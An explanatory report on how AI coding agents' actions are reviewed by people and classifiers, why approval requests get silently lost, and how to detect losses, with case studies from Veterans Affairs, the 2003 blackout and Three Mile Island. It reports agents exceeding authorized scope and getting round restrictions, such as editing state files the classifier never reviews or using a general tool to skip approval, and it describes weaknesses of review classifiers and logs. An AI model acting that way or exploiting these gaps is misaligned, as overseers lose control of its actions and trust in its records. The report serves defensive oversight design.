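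Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine only returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorize actions in a plan that is already under way. Some adaptation does seem to happen. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), usage data show that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. That can work for someone watching a single agent, but a member of a pooled review team sees an isolated request and has no running session to interrupt.

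### How a machine reviewer works

Claude Code's auto mode shows what handing review to a machine involves. Anthropic's *Permission modes* and *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describe these steps, leaving aside a few exceptions:

1. The harness applies fixed rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a person's approval. Auto mode ignores very broad permissions, such as one for every Python program.
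2. If no rule applies, the harness allows actions that only read, and edits to files in the working folder.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, which sees the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also withholds the contents of files and web pages, which may contain hostile instructions.
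4. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. Actions that it clears at this stage run.
5. It then reasons at more length about the actions it flagged, including whether the user authorized them, and allows or blocks each one.
6. If it blocks an action, the agent usually receives the reason and looks for a safer route.
7. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets permission prompts again.

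The longer look in step 5 saves human attention but misses more dangerous actions. In Anthropic's early tests, it cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. The figures for missed actions come from only 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as broader permission than it was. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history.

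Machine review can make the human queue much shorter. The 720 Codex requests in OpenAI's snapshot would take the review team 18 hours. If a machine approved 99.1% of them, people would have only the six or seven it turned away to review, which would take a little over two hours even at 20 minutes each.

Machine review must save people more time than they spend dealing with its mistakes. Bartolucci and Vivo derive this condition for tasks that an AI drafts, but the same calculation applies to review. Sixty requests an hour at 1.5 minutes each need 90 minutes of attention, and the team has 60. If a request that goes through the machine still takes people 0.3 minutes on average, for escalations and repairs, the machine saves 1.2 minutes per request. It must then handle more than 30/(60 × 1.2), or 42%, of the requests for the team to keep up. If repairs raise the average to 1.5 minutes, machine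 review saves no time and can't shorten the queue.

### What the machine misses

In May and June 2026, Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment, but users choose their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work.

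Automated review did much worse in independent tests with vaguer tasks. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests, such as a cleanup that doesn't say exactly what the agent may delete. The system let through 81% of the actions that exceeded the permitted scope. More than a third of all actions that changed something never reached the classifier, because the agent made them by editing project files.

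*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in newer versions of three products. The machine reviewers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. For instance, one user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say to delete only their own.

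Stating the limits helped far more than using a stronger model. When the researchers added a sentence stating which objects the agent could change, the miss rates for the same actions fell to 8% in Claude Code, 20% in Qwen Code and between 20% and 26% in Codex. The reviewers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with these limits, none proposed an out-of-scope action. However, the researchers took the sentences from the answer key, and a real user might forget to state the rule that matters.

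These results are compatible with the 89% in Anthropic's experiment, where the planted commands were clearly dangerous. Yang and colleagues instead used ordinary commands aimed at the wrong target. The deletion of "orders_old" is more like those, since nothing in the command shows that anyone still needs the table. A reviewer might know that someone does, but Anthropic's experiment didn't test such knowledge because its testers were working in an unfamiliar environment. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

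Even with the limits stated, Codex's reviewer also sometimes approved actions that it judged the user probably hadn't authorized, because the damage looked small. In one run, it did this with 16 of the 30 actions that it rated as poorly authorized and of medium risk. A company that wants firm limits has to put them in fixed rules rather than leave them to the machine's judgement.

### When the machine hands the work back

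When auto mode returns to manual prompts after repeated blocks, the person who takes over may be a weaker reviewer than the classifier. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked. At that rate, 85% of blocked commands would run once they reached a person. Approving a command also switches auto mode back on.

There is a reasonable case for the fallback. According to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the company's systems, and a person can often supply that information. People may also pay more attention to a prompt when they haven't seen one for hours than when it is their fiftieth of the afternoon.

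Yan's study gives some reason to doubt that fewer prompts are enough. A model screened the 18 actions for a second group of participants. It allowed eight and left the participants to decide the other ten, including all seven that went too far. Although most of their prompts deserved a refusal, these participants blocked 53.9% of the seven, no better than the 59.6% in the group that saw every action. An 18-action session is too short to show the benefit of a rest from prompts. The prompts also didn't indicate that a model had found the action doubtful, and showing the model's reason might help.

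Falling back to human review can suddenly overload a shared queue. If an update makes the classifier block a common harmless command, hundreds of agents may reach three blocks within minutes and all send requests to the same reviewers. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex instead interrupts the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, and the user can then approve a denied action for one retry. This suits a busy team better because the agent adds no further requests and the blocked action can wait until someone has time to investigate.

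The machine may also fail to give a verdict. When Anthropic's servers return no verdict for an action, Claude Code fails closed and denies the action. A design that forwarded every such action to people would send all 720 requests back to a team that had planned for seven.

### Restricting agents until the queue clears

The planned alternative to reviewing less carefully is to temporarily restrict what agents can do, and existing products have suitable settings. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent can normally read files and write a plan but can't edit the source code until the user approves. Another mode, "dontAsk", blocks every action that would otherwise prompt the user for approval but still runs actions approved in advance. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes company settings that limit the agent to reading, or to making changes inside its workspace.

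People normally choose these settings for a session or a whole company. To use them to handle overload, a company could have its harness switch agents to a restricted mode when the queue reaches an upper limit and back when it falls to a lower one. For a queue with room for 20 requests, the limits might be 15 and 5. With a single limit, agents would switch back and forth as individual requests arrived and left.

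For the team that clears 40 requests an hour, suppose agents send 60 an hour normally and 10 when restricted. The queue grows by 20 an hour until it reaches 15, which takes 30 minutes from a length of 5. It then shrinks by 30 an hour and is back at 5 after 20 minutes. Over the 50-minute cycle, agents send about 33 requests, which is as many as the team can review in that time, and the queue still has room for random bursts. However, the agents are restricted 40% of the time. If they normally sent 100 requests an hour, they would be restricted two thirds of the time, which would be a clear sign to the manager that there are too many agents or too few reviewers.

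The calculation assumes that restricted agents don't save up their requests. If each one collects five and sends them all when the restriction ends, the queue immediately fills again. Plan mode can help, because an agent can combine its next steps into one plan while it waits, and people seem to be better at judging plans than single commands. The harness could also release the agents a few at a time.

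Restricting an agent to reading should include cutting off its network access, as Codex does by default, because an agent that can read a password and reach the internet can send the password somewhere. An agent restricted to reversible actions should be allowed only actions the company can undo. A file edit, for example, is reversible only if someone has saved the earlier version. Claude Code's "acceptEdits" mode, despite its name, also lets the agent delete files in the working folder without asking.

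Agents may find ways around a restriction, often without bad intent. Ji and colleagues observed that when the usual cleanup command was unavailable, agents edited the files that stored the system's state instead. The classifier doesn't review such edits, and auto mode missed 92.9% of the out-of-scope actions in those tasks. Besides blocking the delete command, the harness therefore has to protect the data itself, for example by giving the agent a read-only database account.

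Asking each user to write the restrictions may not relieve the queue much. Yan had a third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still saw 10.9 prompts on average, instead of 18. They approved two thirds of the overreaching actions that reached them, more than either of the other groups. For a shared queue, the company would do better to set the restricted mode itself, before the first overload.

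## How items go missing without anyone noticing

A company can restrict its agents or call in more reviewers only if it knows that requests are going unreviewed, and often it doesn't. In a silent drop, an item goes unreviewed without the producer or the reviewer noticing, and the record doesn't show that it was missed. An overflowing queue can cause this, but so can a wrong address or someone tidying the queue with good intentions.

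### The places where a request can vanish

Suppose an agent that handles a company's invoices receives an email saying that a supplier has changed banks, and asks for approval to replace the account number. If that request is lost, a harness that fails closed will block the change, which leaves the supplier unpaid if the email was genuine. A harness that fails open will make the change without review, which could send the company's payments to a fraudster.

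A request for human approval can go missing in at least six places. When everything works, the harness detects that an action needs approval and sends a request. A message service holds the request in a buffer and passes it to the right team's queue. The request then appears on a reviewer's screen, the reviewer opens it and decides, and the harness records the decision.

| Where it vanishes | What the agent sees | What the reviewer sees | What the dashboard shows |
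|---|---|---|---|
| Never sent | The action runs as if it needed no approval | Nothing | Nothing |
| Refused by a full buffer | An error, or "submitted" if the harness hides the error | A long list, as on any busy day | A queue at its limit |
| Sent to a queue nobody reads | "Delivered" | Nothing | A successful delivery |
| Expired | A timeout, or an approval by default | A shorter list | Short waiting times |
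| Shown but never opened | "In review" | One line among hundreds | A request that has reached a reviewer |
| Cleared to reduce a backlog | "Closed" | An empty list | An unusually productive day |

The harness may never send a request because it doesn't recognise that the action needs approval. For example, the company may require approval for a tool called "change bank details", while the agent makes the same change with a general tool for editing supplier records. When review happens after the action, the harness can crash before it records what the agent did. U.S. Bank's caps had a similar effect, because the software never raised alerts beyond the limit. Measuring the queue can't reveal these losses, because the items never entered it.

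A full buffer causes a silent drop only if some program between the buffer and the agent hides the error, as Linux does by default when it drops a UDP packet. Programmers sometimes hide errors for good reasons, such as to keep a failed log message from crashing an application, but if someone reuses that code to send approval requests, those can disappear unnoticed too. A graph of the queue's length doesn't help much, because a full queue with room for 20 requests holds 20 whether the system turns away two an hour or two hundred.

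Requests end up in an unread queue when the harness sends them to a team that no longer exists, an employee who has left, or a default destination for anything it can't match. The delivery succeeds, so every program involved correctly reports success.

Expiry makes waiting times look short. If the harness removes each request after 15 minutes, no queued request is ever older than that, even if 60 arrive each hour and the team clears 40. The average time to a decision also stays below 15 minutes, because it covers only the requests that got a decision.

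A request can also go missing after it reaches a reviewer's screen. Software often counts a request as delivered once it appears in a list, but a reviewer who works through 300 requests from the top may never reach the second page. If several reviewers share the list, each may assume that someone else is handling a difficult request. In these cases nobody makes a decision, so there is no reviewer to name in the record, whereas an approval given without reading at least shows who approved the request.

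Someone who comes back from holiday to 600 old requests can select them all and close them as "no action needed" in about a minute. A team that reviews 320 requests in an eight-hour day then appears to have finished 920. Over a month of 20 working days, its average appears to rise from 40 an hour to about 44, so whoever plans next year's staffing will overestimate what the team can do. If the harness treats "closed" as "approved", the company may also pay a fraudster whose request was among the 600.

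If one request in a hundred is lost at each of the six places, about 94% reach a recorded decision, and a team that should receive 32 requests an hour misses 15 a day. The engineers at each step could still truthfully report a 99% success rate.

Losses can also hide an overload, as the caps did at U.S. Bank. If agents send 60 requests an hour and 25 are lost before they reach the queue, the team receives 35 and has a load factor of 0.875. If an engineer then fixed the fault that was losing requests, the fix would seem to have caused the overload.

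### Lost medical orders at Veterans Affairs

On 24 October 2020, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) medical centre in Spokane, Washington, began using a new records system from Cerner. The VA Office of Inspector General's *New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events of Patient Harm* (2022) reports that the system had failed to deliver more than 11,000 medical orders by June 2021. Of these, 8,531 were for radiology, mostly X-rays, and 2,512 were for other services, such as follow-up appointments.

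Orders went missing because they were misrouted, which would have happened even if the queue had been empty. To place an order, a doctor had to choose a location from a drop-down list, which included locations that didn't work for that type of order. If the doctor chose one of these, the system indicated that the order had gone through but sent it to a holding place called the unknown queue. The clinic that should have scheduled the patient received nothing.

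Most hospital staff could not see inside the unknown queue. A Cerner employee had to send them a daily list of its contents, and they cancelled and re-entered each order by hand. VA could not produce the list itself until March 2022.

The old system had handled the same mistake much better. When a doctor entered an invalid order, it refused the order with an alert and did not let the doctor sign, while the doctor was still thinking about that patient and could easily choose another location. A VA briefing compared the new system to a post office that stuffs "undeliverable mail behind a bush" instead of returning it. The new system did not alert the doctor, and someone else had to discover the mistake weeks later.

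Patients were the first to notice, and asked about scans that nobody had scheduled. Four days after the launch, a radiology technician reported a lost order, and the next day Cerner's support staff found more than 2,000 others. Cerner then took until September 2021 to finish removing the unmatched locations from the list, and did not add a warning for doctors until February 2022, 16 months after the launch.

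VA's clinical reviewers found 149 cases of harm in 1,286 assessments and classified 2 as major, 52 as moderate and 95 as minor. In one of the major cases, a clinician had ordered psychiatric follow-up for a homeless patient at risk of suicide, but nobody scheduled it. The patient later called a crisis line with a plan to kill himself and was hospitalized. In one of the minor cases, a patient with uncontrolled diabetes waited 14 months for an appointment to get treatment and advice. The inspectors took these figures from VA without checking them independently, and the reviewers may have missed some cases of harm.

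In June 2022, the official in charge of the records programme told the inspectors that the work on the unknown queue was complete and that it held 28 orders on average. The inspectors had counted 522 that morning and 206 on a day in May. Both counts were far above the average, and one very bad day would not explain both. The average is also a poor measure, because even a queue of 28 may contain the psychiatric appointment.

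VA's deputy secretary disputed parts of the report. He attributed most unfulfilled orders to human error, such as data entry mistakes, and argued that the radiology orders should not be counted because they were not really unfulfilled. The VA Office of Inspector General replied that staff had to deal with all of those orders, and that the system accepted invalid orders by design. Without the radiology orders, the count would still be 2,512. A doctor who picks the wrong location does make a mistake, but the software offered that location and then confirmed the choice.

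The unknown queue was a reasonable idea. Cerner offered it to all its customers to catch orders that the software could not deliver, and a Cerner manager told the inspectors that other customers monitored and worked through theirs. Hospital leaders in the region opposed removing it, presumably because undeliverable orders might then disappear altogether. An agent harness could use a similar queue for requests it can't match to a team, as long as a specific person has to empty it and the harness tells the agent that its request has not reached a reviewer.

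At VA, nobody had that job at first, because the people who would have done it didn't know the queue existed. Cerner later produced documentation saying that a VA leader had approved the queue in January 2020, but that leader told the inspectors they hadn't known about it before the launch. Both accounts could be true if the approval was one item in a long list of settings. A company could similarly approve a harness's default destination without realising that requests will go there.

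### FirstEnergy's alarms

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut off power to an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It began in Ohio, where operators at the utility FirstEnergy relied on computer alarms to notice changes on the grid. The last valid alarm arrived at 14:14. The operators didn't know that the alarms had stopped, and took the lack of them to mean that conditions were satisfactory.

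The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) confirms that the alarm program failed before its input buffers overflowed. The program stalled while processing an alarm, and new grid data built up until it overflowed the buffers. Larger buffers would have held the data longer, but the operators still wouldn't have received an alarm.

The rest of the control system kept collecting accurate measurements. If the operators had known that the alarms had failed, they could have checked the grid screen by screen, though this would have been slow. They had no reason to do so while they trusted the alarms.

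FirstEnergy's backup server did not get its stalled alarm program working again. When the server running the alarm program failed at 14:41, the system automatically moved the programs on it to the backup, but the alarm program was still stalled after the move. The backup failed 13 minutes later. Both failures automatically paged the company's IT staff, who did not tell the operators.

At 15:08, the IT staff finished restarting the main server. The startup checks showed that the computer and all expected processes were running, so the staff believed they had fixed the problem. The alarm program was running but still frozen, and the staff didn't ask the operators whether alarms were coming in again. A check that an agent's review service is "up" could mislead a company in the same way, since a service can run all day without passing on any requests.

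The paper charts in the control room were also falsely reassuring, because they kept scrolling while their pens drew flat lines at the last valid measurement. Investigators found no indication that any operator noticed.

People outside the control room noticed problems. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility, AEP, called about a line that had briefly gone out of service five minutes earlier. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the information as inaccurate or irrelevant. Between 15:05 and 15:42, three major lines failed after touching overgrown trees, and again no alarm appeared. Other organisations and FirstEnergy's own field staff also called, but the operators trusted their screens more than the callers.

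An operator told the IT staff about the alarm problem at 15:42, which was 88 minutes after the last alarm by the task force's times. NERC, the organisation responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, says more than 90 minutes passed before the operators began to suspect the alarms. On a typical day, it says, scores of routine alarms would have printed in that time.

Trees brought down the three lines. NERC still counts FirstEnergy's lack of any system for detecting an alarm failure among the causes of the blackout, because operators who knew about the first lost line could have taken corrective action and warned their neighbours. After another important line failed shortly before 16:06, stopping the spread of the blackout would have been difficult or impossible.

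The alarm system may have failed when it did partly because of the trouble on the grid. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* explains that two processes changed the same data at the same time, an error that programmers call a race condition. This could happen only within a window of milliseconds, and it took an unusual combination of events and alarms on the grid to trigger it. The bug had never appeared in more than three million hours of operation recorded by GE Energy, which made the software. A monitoring program can thus work for years in normal conditions and fail in the abnormal ones it is meant to report, so a long record without failures is weak evidence that it will work in an emergency. One case can't show how common such failures are.

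### The alarm printer at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), more than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than two and a half hours behind, and at one point it jammed and lost information.

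Most of the delayed alarms were presumably still going to print, so a count of lost items would have been fairly low. But the leak through the valve lasted a little over two hours, so with a delay of two and a half hours, an alarm from the start of the leak would have printed only after the leak was over. In review after action, a record that arrives too late for anyone to limit the damage is little better than a lost one, even though the dashboard will eventually count it as reviewed.

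A light on the control panel caused a more serious misunderstanding. It showed that the valve had been sent a signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed, and they did not heed other signs of a leak. A dashboard that shows how many requests the harness has sent for review can lead to the same mistake.

The printer was only one of many problems. The Commission also criticised the operators' training, the plant's procedures and the layout of the control room, and the accident might well have happened even with a faster printer. The engineering firm had recognised the danger of too many alarms while designing the plant but never resolved it. After an incident in April 1978, an operator complained to his superiors about the control room, and the utility took no corrective action.

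The reactor's supplier had installed a separate data recorder for the plant's start-up and never removed it. Although nobody had required the plant to keep one, the recorder luckily preserved much of the evidence investigators later needed.

### Silence as good news

An empty list of problems can mean there are no problems or the list has stopped working. At FirstEnergy, the operators assumed there were no problems, and at the VA, a doctor who heard nothing more about an order could assume the clinic was handling it. Such assumptions are usually sensible, because systems work most of the time and people couldn't get much done if they had to confirm every order by telephone.

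The less often people normally hear from a system, the longer it can be silent before they should worry. At FirstEnergy, an hour and a half without an alarm was very unusual, but many important queues are quiet even when they work. Suppose a company has a separate queue for database deletions that receives an average of two requests per five-day week. If the requests arrive at random, the queue is empty on about two days in three. It could stop working on Monday and nobody would have a reason to wonder before the following week. The rarest requests are often the most dangerous, so a failure tends to go unnoticed for longer in the queues for actions that most need review.

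Missing alerts can also lead people to dismiss warnings from elsewhere. FirstEnergy's operators checked callers' reports against their own screens and believed the screens, which had failed. Similarly, a reviewer who gets a complaint about an agent might check the queue, find no alert about it, and conclude that the complaint is mistaken.

Lost items usually come to light when somebody is waiting for the result. Some of VA's patients, for example, asked about the scans they were expecting. In review before action, the agent is waiting, and its owner may eventually wonder why the work has stopped. In review after action, the agent carries on without waiting. If it changed a supplier's bank details, neither the supplier nor the finance team knows that a reviewer was supposed to look at the record. Silent drops are therefore likely to last longest in review after action, where the harm may already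 have happened.

### Why losses coincide with danger

Requests tend to be more dangerous when there are more of them. When a server fails, an agent that was doing routine work inside its sandbox may try unfamiliar commands that need approval. Other agents that depend on the same server will do so at the same time. Many of the extra requests will be harmless, but a larger share than usual may be mistakes, because nobody planned for the situation.

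Suppose the team that clears 40 requests an hour has room for 20 in its queue and works 40 hours a week. In each of 39 hours, 32 requests arrive, and 1% are harmful. In the remaining hour, something goes wrong and 120 requests arrive, 10% of them harmful.

During the 39 ordinary hours, the system loses about 3 of 1,248 requests. In the bad hour, 120 requests arrive. The team reviews 40, and the queue, which normally holds about 4, has room for 16 more, so the system loses the other 64. Over the whole week it loses about 5% of all requests, but if it loses harmful and harmless requests at the same rate within each hour, it loses about 6 of the week's 24 harmful ones, or 26%. A weekly report that 95% of requests went through review would be accurate, but it would mislead the manager about how many harmful requests were missed.

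The team may also shrink when it has the most to do, because the people who can judge a database command are often the ones who have to repair the database. If half the reviewers leave to deal with the failure, the rest clear 20 requests in the bad hour and the system loses 84 of the 120.

The overflow policy determines which part of an incident goes missing. A queue that discards the newest requests loses the ones that show how the incident developed. A queue that discards the oldest may lose the action that started the incident, which an investigator will probably want to see first.

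The three cases support this pattern to different degrees. Three Mile Island is the clearest, because the accident produced the alarms that overwhelmed the printer. At FirstEnergy, unusual conditions on the grid triggered the bug, and the overflow came afterwards. VA lost orders during routine operation and for a routine reason, although the first 2,000 or so came from the changeover, when staff copied radiology orders out of the old system by hand. Someone who wants a harmful action to escape review can also raise the load on purpose.

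## How silent drops can be detected

A lost request leaves nothing to inspect, so it has to be found by comparing two records of the same work. If an agent sent 257 requests and the review queue received 256, one is missing. This comparison can't detect a request that is absent from both records, so it matters a great deal who writes each record and at what point.

### Sequence numbers

The harness can number the requests it sends. Suppose the invoice agent's harness sends requests 811 to 814, and number 813, about the supplier's new bank account, gets lost. When 814 arrives, the queue's software can detect the gap and have the harness resend 813. It should wait briefly first, because the request may just be late.

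The gap appears only once a later request arrives. If the last request on a Friday evening goes missing, nobody can tell before Monday. The queue for database deletions receives two requests a week, so the next one comes two and a half working days later on average. If the connection to the queue has failed completely, no later request arrives and no gap appears.

A request that disappears before it gets a number leaves no gap in the sequence. This can happen when the harness doesn't recognise that an action needs approval. To catch this, the harness can number every tool call and send the queue a one-line note about each call it classifies as needing no approval. If an agent then changed a supplier's bank account with the general tool for editing supplier records, the call would appear in the sequence, though someone would still have to notice what it changed. If each agent has its own sequence,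 the queue also needs a list of the agents that should be running, so that it can detect an agent whose requests all disappear.

### Heartbeats

A heartbeat is a short message that a program sends at fixed intervals, such as every minute, to show that it is still working. If the message includes the last number the harness issued, it also solves the Friday problem. If the heartbeat includes the number 815 but the queue has received nothing after 814, the mismatch exposes the loss within a minute.

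Without that number, a heartbeat shows only that the sender is running and the connection is open. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested this kind of signal on Oathpost, a service that decides whether an agent's tool calls may run and saves each decision in a database before it answers. Shaw crashed, froze or slowed the parts the service depends on, while a monitor checked four times a second whether the service was healthy. It answered every check within a quarter of a second, except in the runs where Shaw killed the service itself. But while the database was down after a crash, more than 90% of the agents' requests got no decision.

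A better heartbeat takes the same route as the requests and counts as received only when it appears on a reviewer's screen. At FirstEnergy, a test alarm every few minutes would probably have shown the operators that the alarm program had stopped.

Even this kind of heartbeat can miss a partial loss. Suppose the queue loses one item in ten at random, and a monitor raises an alarm after three missed heartbeats in a row. With one heartbeat a minute, the alarm would take about 18 hours on average to go off. At 32 requests an hour, the team would have lost nearly 60 requests by then. Counting all the missed heartbeats works better, since about six of the 60 heartbeats sent each hour would go missing.

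### Loss counters

The program that discards items can add one to a counter each time. This takes almost no memory or computing power, and the counter keeps working when there is no room to store the items. But it doesn't show which items were lost, and it misses losses that the program doesn't recognise, such as a request delivered to a team that no longer exists.

A counter can also be wrong. In March 2017 Steve Grubb, who works on Linux auditing, started a computer with room for 8,192 audit records. The system recorded only 644 events during startup, but its counter showed 73 lost. The failure flag was set to 1, so the kernel should have written a message to the system log if any records were lost, but there was no such message.

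Moore (2017), who maintained the code, had seen the same count of 73 a few days earlier and soon found a likely cause. Before auditd is running, the kernel prints audit records to the system log. Linux limits how many lines it prints in a short time, and when a record exceeded that limit, the code counted it as lost. *Audit*, an older patch to the same part of the kernel, shows that the code still kept the record to deliver once auditd was ready. The 73 records had therefore probably not been lost. Grubb found the same problem in kernels as old as version 4.5.5, and Moore (2017), in *Lost events during boot*, concluded that the counter had been broken for a while.

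A report in Bugzilla, Red Hat's public bug tracker, describes the opposite error. Records of blocked access attempts sometimes disappeared early in startup without any warning of the loss. A developer suspected that audit records and the warnings about lost records shared one limit on printed messages with the rest of the kernel. If so, a burst of unrelated messages could use up the limit and suppress both.

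A team should test a loss counter before relying on it. In a test queue with room for 20 requests, the team can stop all reviews, send 25 requests, and check that the counter rises by exactly five. During normal work, the team can compare the counter with the number of requests sent minus the number that arrived. If agents sent 60 requests and 40 arrived, 20 were lost, so a counter that shows 12 has missed eight.

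### Hash-linked logs

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. In a hash-linked log, also called a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry also covers the fingerprint before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), e_i)

where e_i is the text of entry i, h_i is its fingerprint, and H is the function that computes it. If someone later deletes the entry about the bank account from the middle of the log, the fingerprint of the next entry no longer matches. A person who controls the whole log could recompute every later fingerprint, so an outside party should hold a recent one for comparison.

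If the newest entries go missing, the rest of the chain still matches. Shaw showed this by letting the database report each decision as saved before it had reached the disk, and then crashing the database. Over five runs, seven decisions disappeared after the service had reported them to the software that made the requests. Every chain was shorter but still passed verification. With the normal, safer setting, no reported decisions were lost in 70 runs. An outside copy of the latest fingerprint would reveal the loss, but only if someone made it after the lost entries were added.

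A hash chain also can't reveal an entry that nobody wrote. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, made a coding agent's harness falsify its own log as it ran. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

Ordinary software also leaves things out of its logs. When a model sends several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects the reply and records neither the calls nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs with an unmodified copy, 19 logs were missing tool calls that the model had made. A reviewer could not have learned from those logs that the agent had attempted these calls.

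Careful reading doesn't make up for this. Dai and colleagues also altered one place in each of 115 logs and asked AI models and people to judge whether each log had been changed. The model that best distinguished altered logs from untouched ones flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the untouched ones. A majority vote of three human readers flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the untouched ones.

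Much of the 2026 work on agent logs aims to prevent records from being changed later. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a standard format with linked records. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) states that its system protects the events it records but does not guarantee that every event reaches it. Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, asks for more, including an unbroken sequence of records and a custodian independent of the company that runs the agent. These requirements would expose a gap in the sequence, but not an action the company never reported.

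### Receipts

A receipt, in the sense used here, is proof of a decision about one exact action, and the action can't run without it. For the change of bank account, the process could work like this:

1. The harness sends the exact change for review, including the supplier and the new account number.
2. A reviewer approves it. The review system signs a receipt that contains a hash of those details, the reviewer's name, an expiry time and the number of permitted uses, which is one.
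3. The agent sends the change and the receipt to the accounting server.
4. The server computes the hash of the change it has received, compares it with the receipt, and marks the receipt as used.
5. If everything matches, the server makes the change and stores the receipt's number beside it.

If the request gets lost, there is no receipt and the server refuses the change. The agent also can't get approval for one account number and then enter another. A click on "confirm" in the agent's own chat window wouldn't be enough, because the agent's software writes the record of that click. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates this distinction with an invented case in which an email needs a grant that names its recipient and attachment. A separate server issues the grants, and its log contains none for the email, so the email broke the rule despite the click.

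If an agent repeated a request and got a new receipt each time, one approval could authorise two payments. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) therefore ties the permitted uses to the user's original confirmation, and a repeated request returns the existing record.

This arrangement prevents unreviewed actions on any server that checks receipts. An agent can still change bank details without review if the server that handles those changes checks receipts but the general record-editing tool bypasses that server.

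Receipts also don't reveal a lost request whose action never ran. If a request to cancel a leaked password disappears, no server has an action to record. Most logging software writes a record when something happens, according to a 2026 draft on decision records at the IETF, which develops internet standards. It therefore can't show that a permitted action never took place.

Refusals need records for the same reason. Oathpost handles at most 64 requests at once and immediately returns an error to the agent's software for any more. It doesn't record these refusals, so an investigator reading the decision log can't see them. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management(AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents, requires receipts for denied and deferred actions as well as allowed ones. Systems should also produce receipts for requests refused because the queue is full.

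Saving every decision before answering slows the service down. On a laptop, Oathpost typically handled about 58 decisions a second for one customer with acceptable delays. That could limit machine review of every tool call, but not a team of people who make 40 decisions an hour.

### Reconciliation

Reconciliation compares what agents did with what the review system knows about. For a given period, the following should hold:

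actions carried out = approved beforehand + sent for later review + recorded as discarded

The second term includes records that reviewers have examined and records still waiting for review. The third includes actions that ran even though the queue had dropped their requests or records.

Suppose agents made 300 changes on a company's accounting server on Tuesday. The next morning, someone compares the changes with the review system, first by counting its entries and then by matching each entry to a change.

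| | Entries in the review system | Changes they match |
|---|---|---|
| Approved beforehand | 214 | 206 |
| Sent for later review | 61 | 61 |
| Recorded as discarded | 14 | 14 |
| Total | 289 | 281 |
| Changes on the accounting server | 300 | 300 |
| Unexplained | 11 | 19 |

The plain count gives 11 unreviewed changes, but the real number is 19. Six approvals were for changes that never happened because the agents crashed first. Two others were duplicates, because the harness resent the requests after a timeout. These eight extra approvals offset eight unreviewed changes in the count. Matching individual entries is therefore much safer, and the receipt numbers stored on the server make that easy.

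Tracing the 19 unmatched changes then helps locate the gaps in review. In this example, agents made 12 of them with the general record-editing tool, which never asked for approval. The approval requests for the other seven had gone to a team that no longer exists, and the harness treated them as approved when they expired.

Extra entries are common in real systems. In Shaw's tests, 3.6% of decisions arrived more than two seconds after the request, when the agent's software would already have timed out, so an "allowed" log entry doesn't prove that the action ran. In another test, 65 tool calls had two records each, one from the service and one from software that had timed out and let the call run.

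The period needs a clear boundary, or a change approved at 23:59 and made at 00:01 will look like an error on both days. Abak (2026), in *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation*, sets out similar rules for instructions that tell an agent to stop. Anyone who claims a complete count must first define which instructions it covers and set a cutoff time. Each instruction must fall into exactly one class, such as confirmed, failed or unconfirmed, and the classes must add up to the total. The rules also don't allow anyone to treat a missing failure report as success or a missing confirmation as proof of failure.

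A second comparison catches the lost password request. Every request an agent made should be approved, refused, waiting, expired or recorded as discarded. Counting has to start before requests enter the queue, ideally where the model's tool calls reach the harness.

### Who should do the counting

The count of actions has to come from the tool or server that carries them out. Suppose an agent sends four emails but its log records only three. A review queue filled from that log will also show three, so comparing the two won't reveal the missing email. In Zhao's example, the company's mail gateway shows four emails and the agent's signed log shows three, which reveals the omission.

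Zhao also proves that better analysis can't replace the second source. Suppose that every email an agent sent on a given day had approval, or that it also sent one without approval and left it out of its log. If the company has only that log, its records are identical in both cases. Any analysis of them gives the same result, so it can't reliably show that every email had approval.

The queue's own records are no better as a source, because they omit items that never reached it. Even when the queue is correct, reports about it may be unreliable, which is why the VA inspectors' own count of 522 orders was better evidence than the average they had been given.

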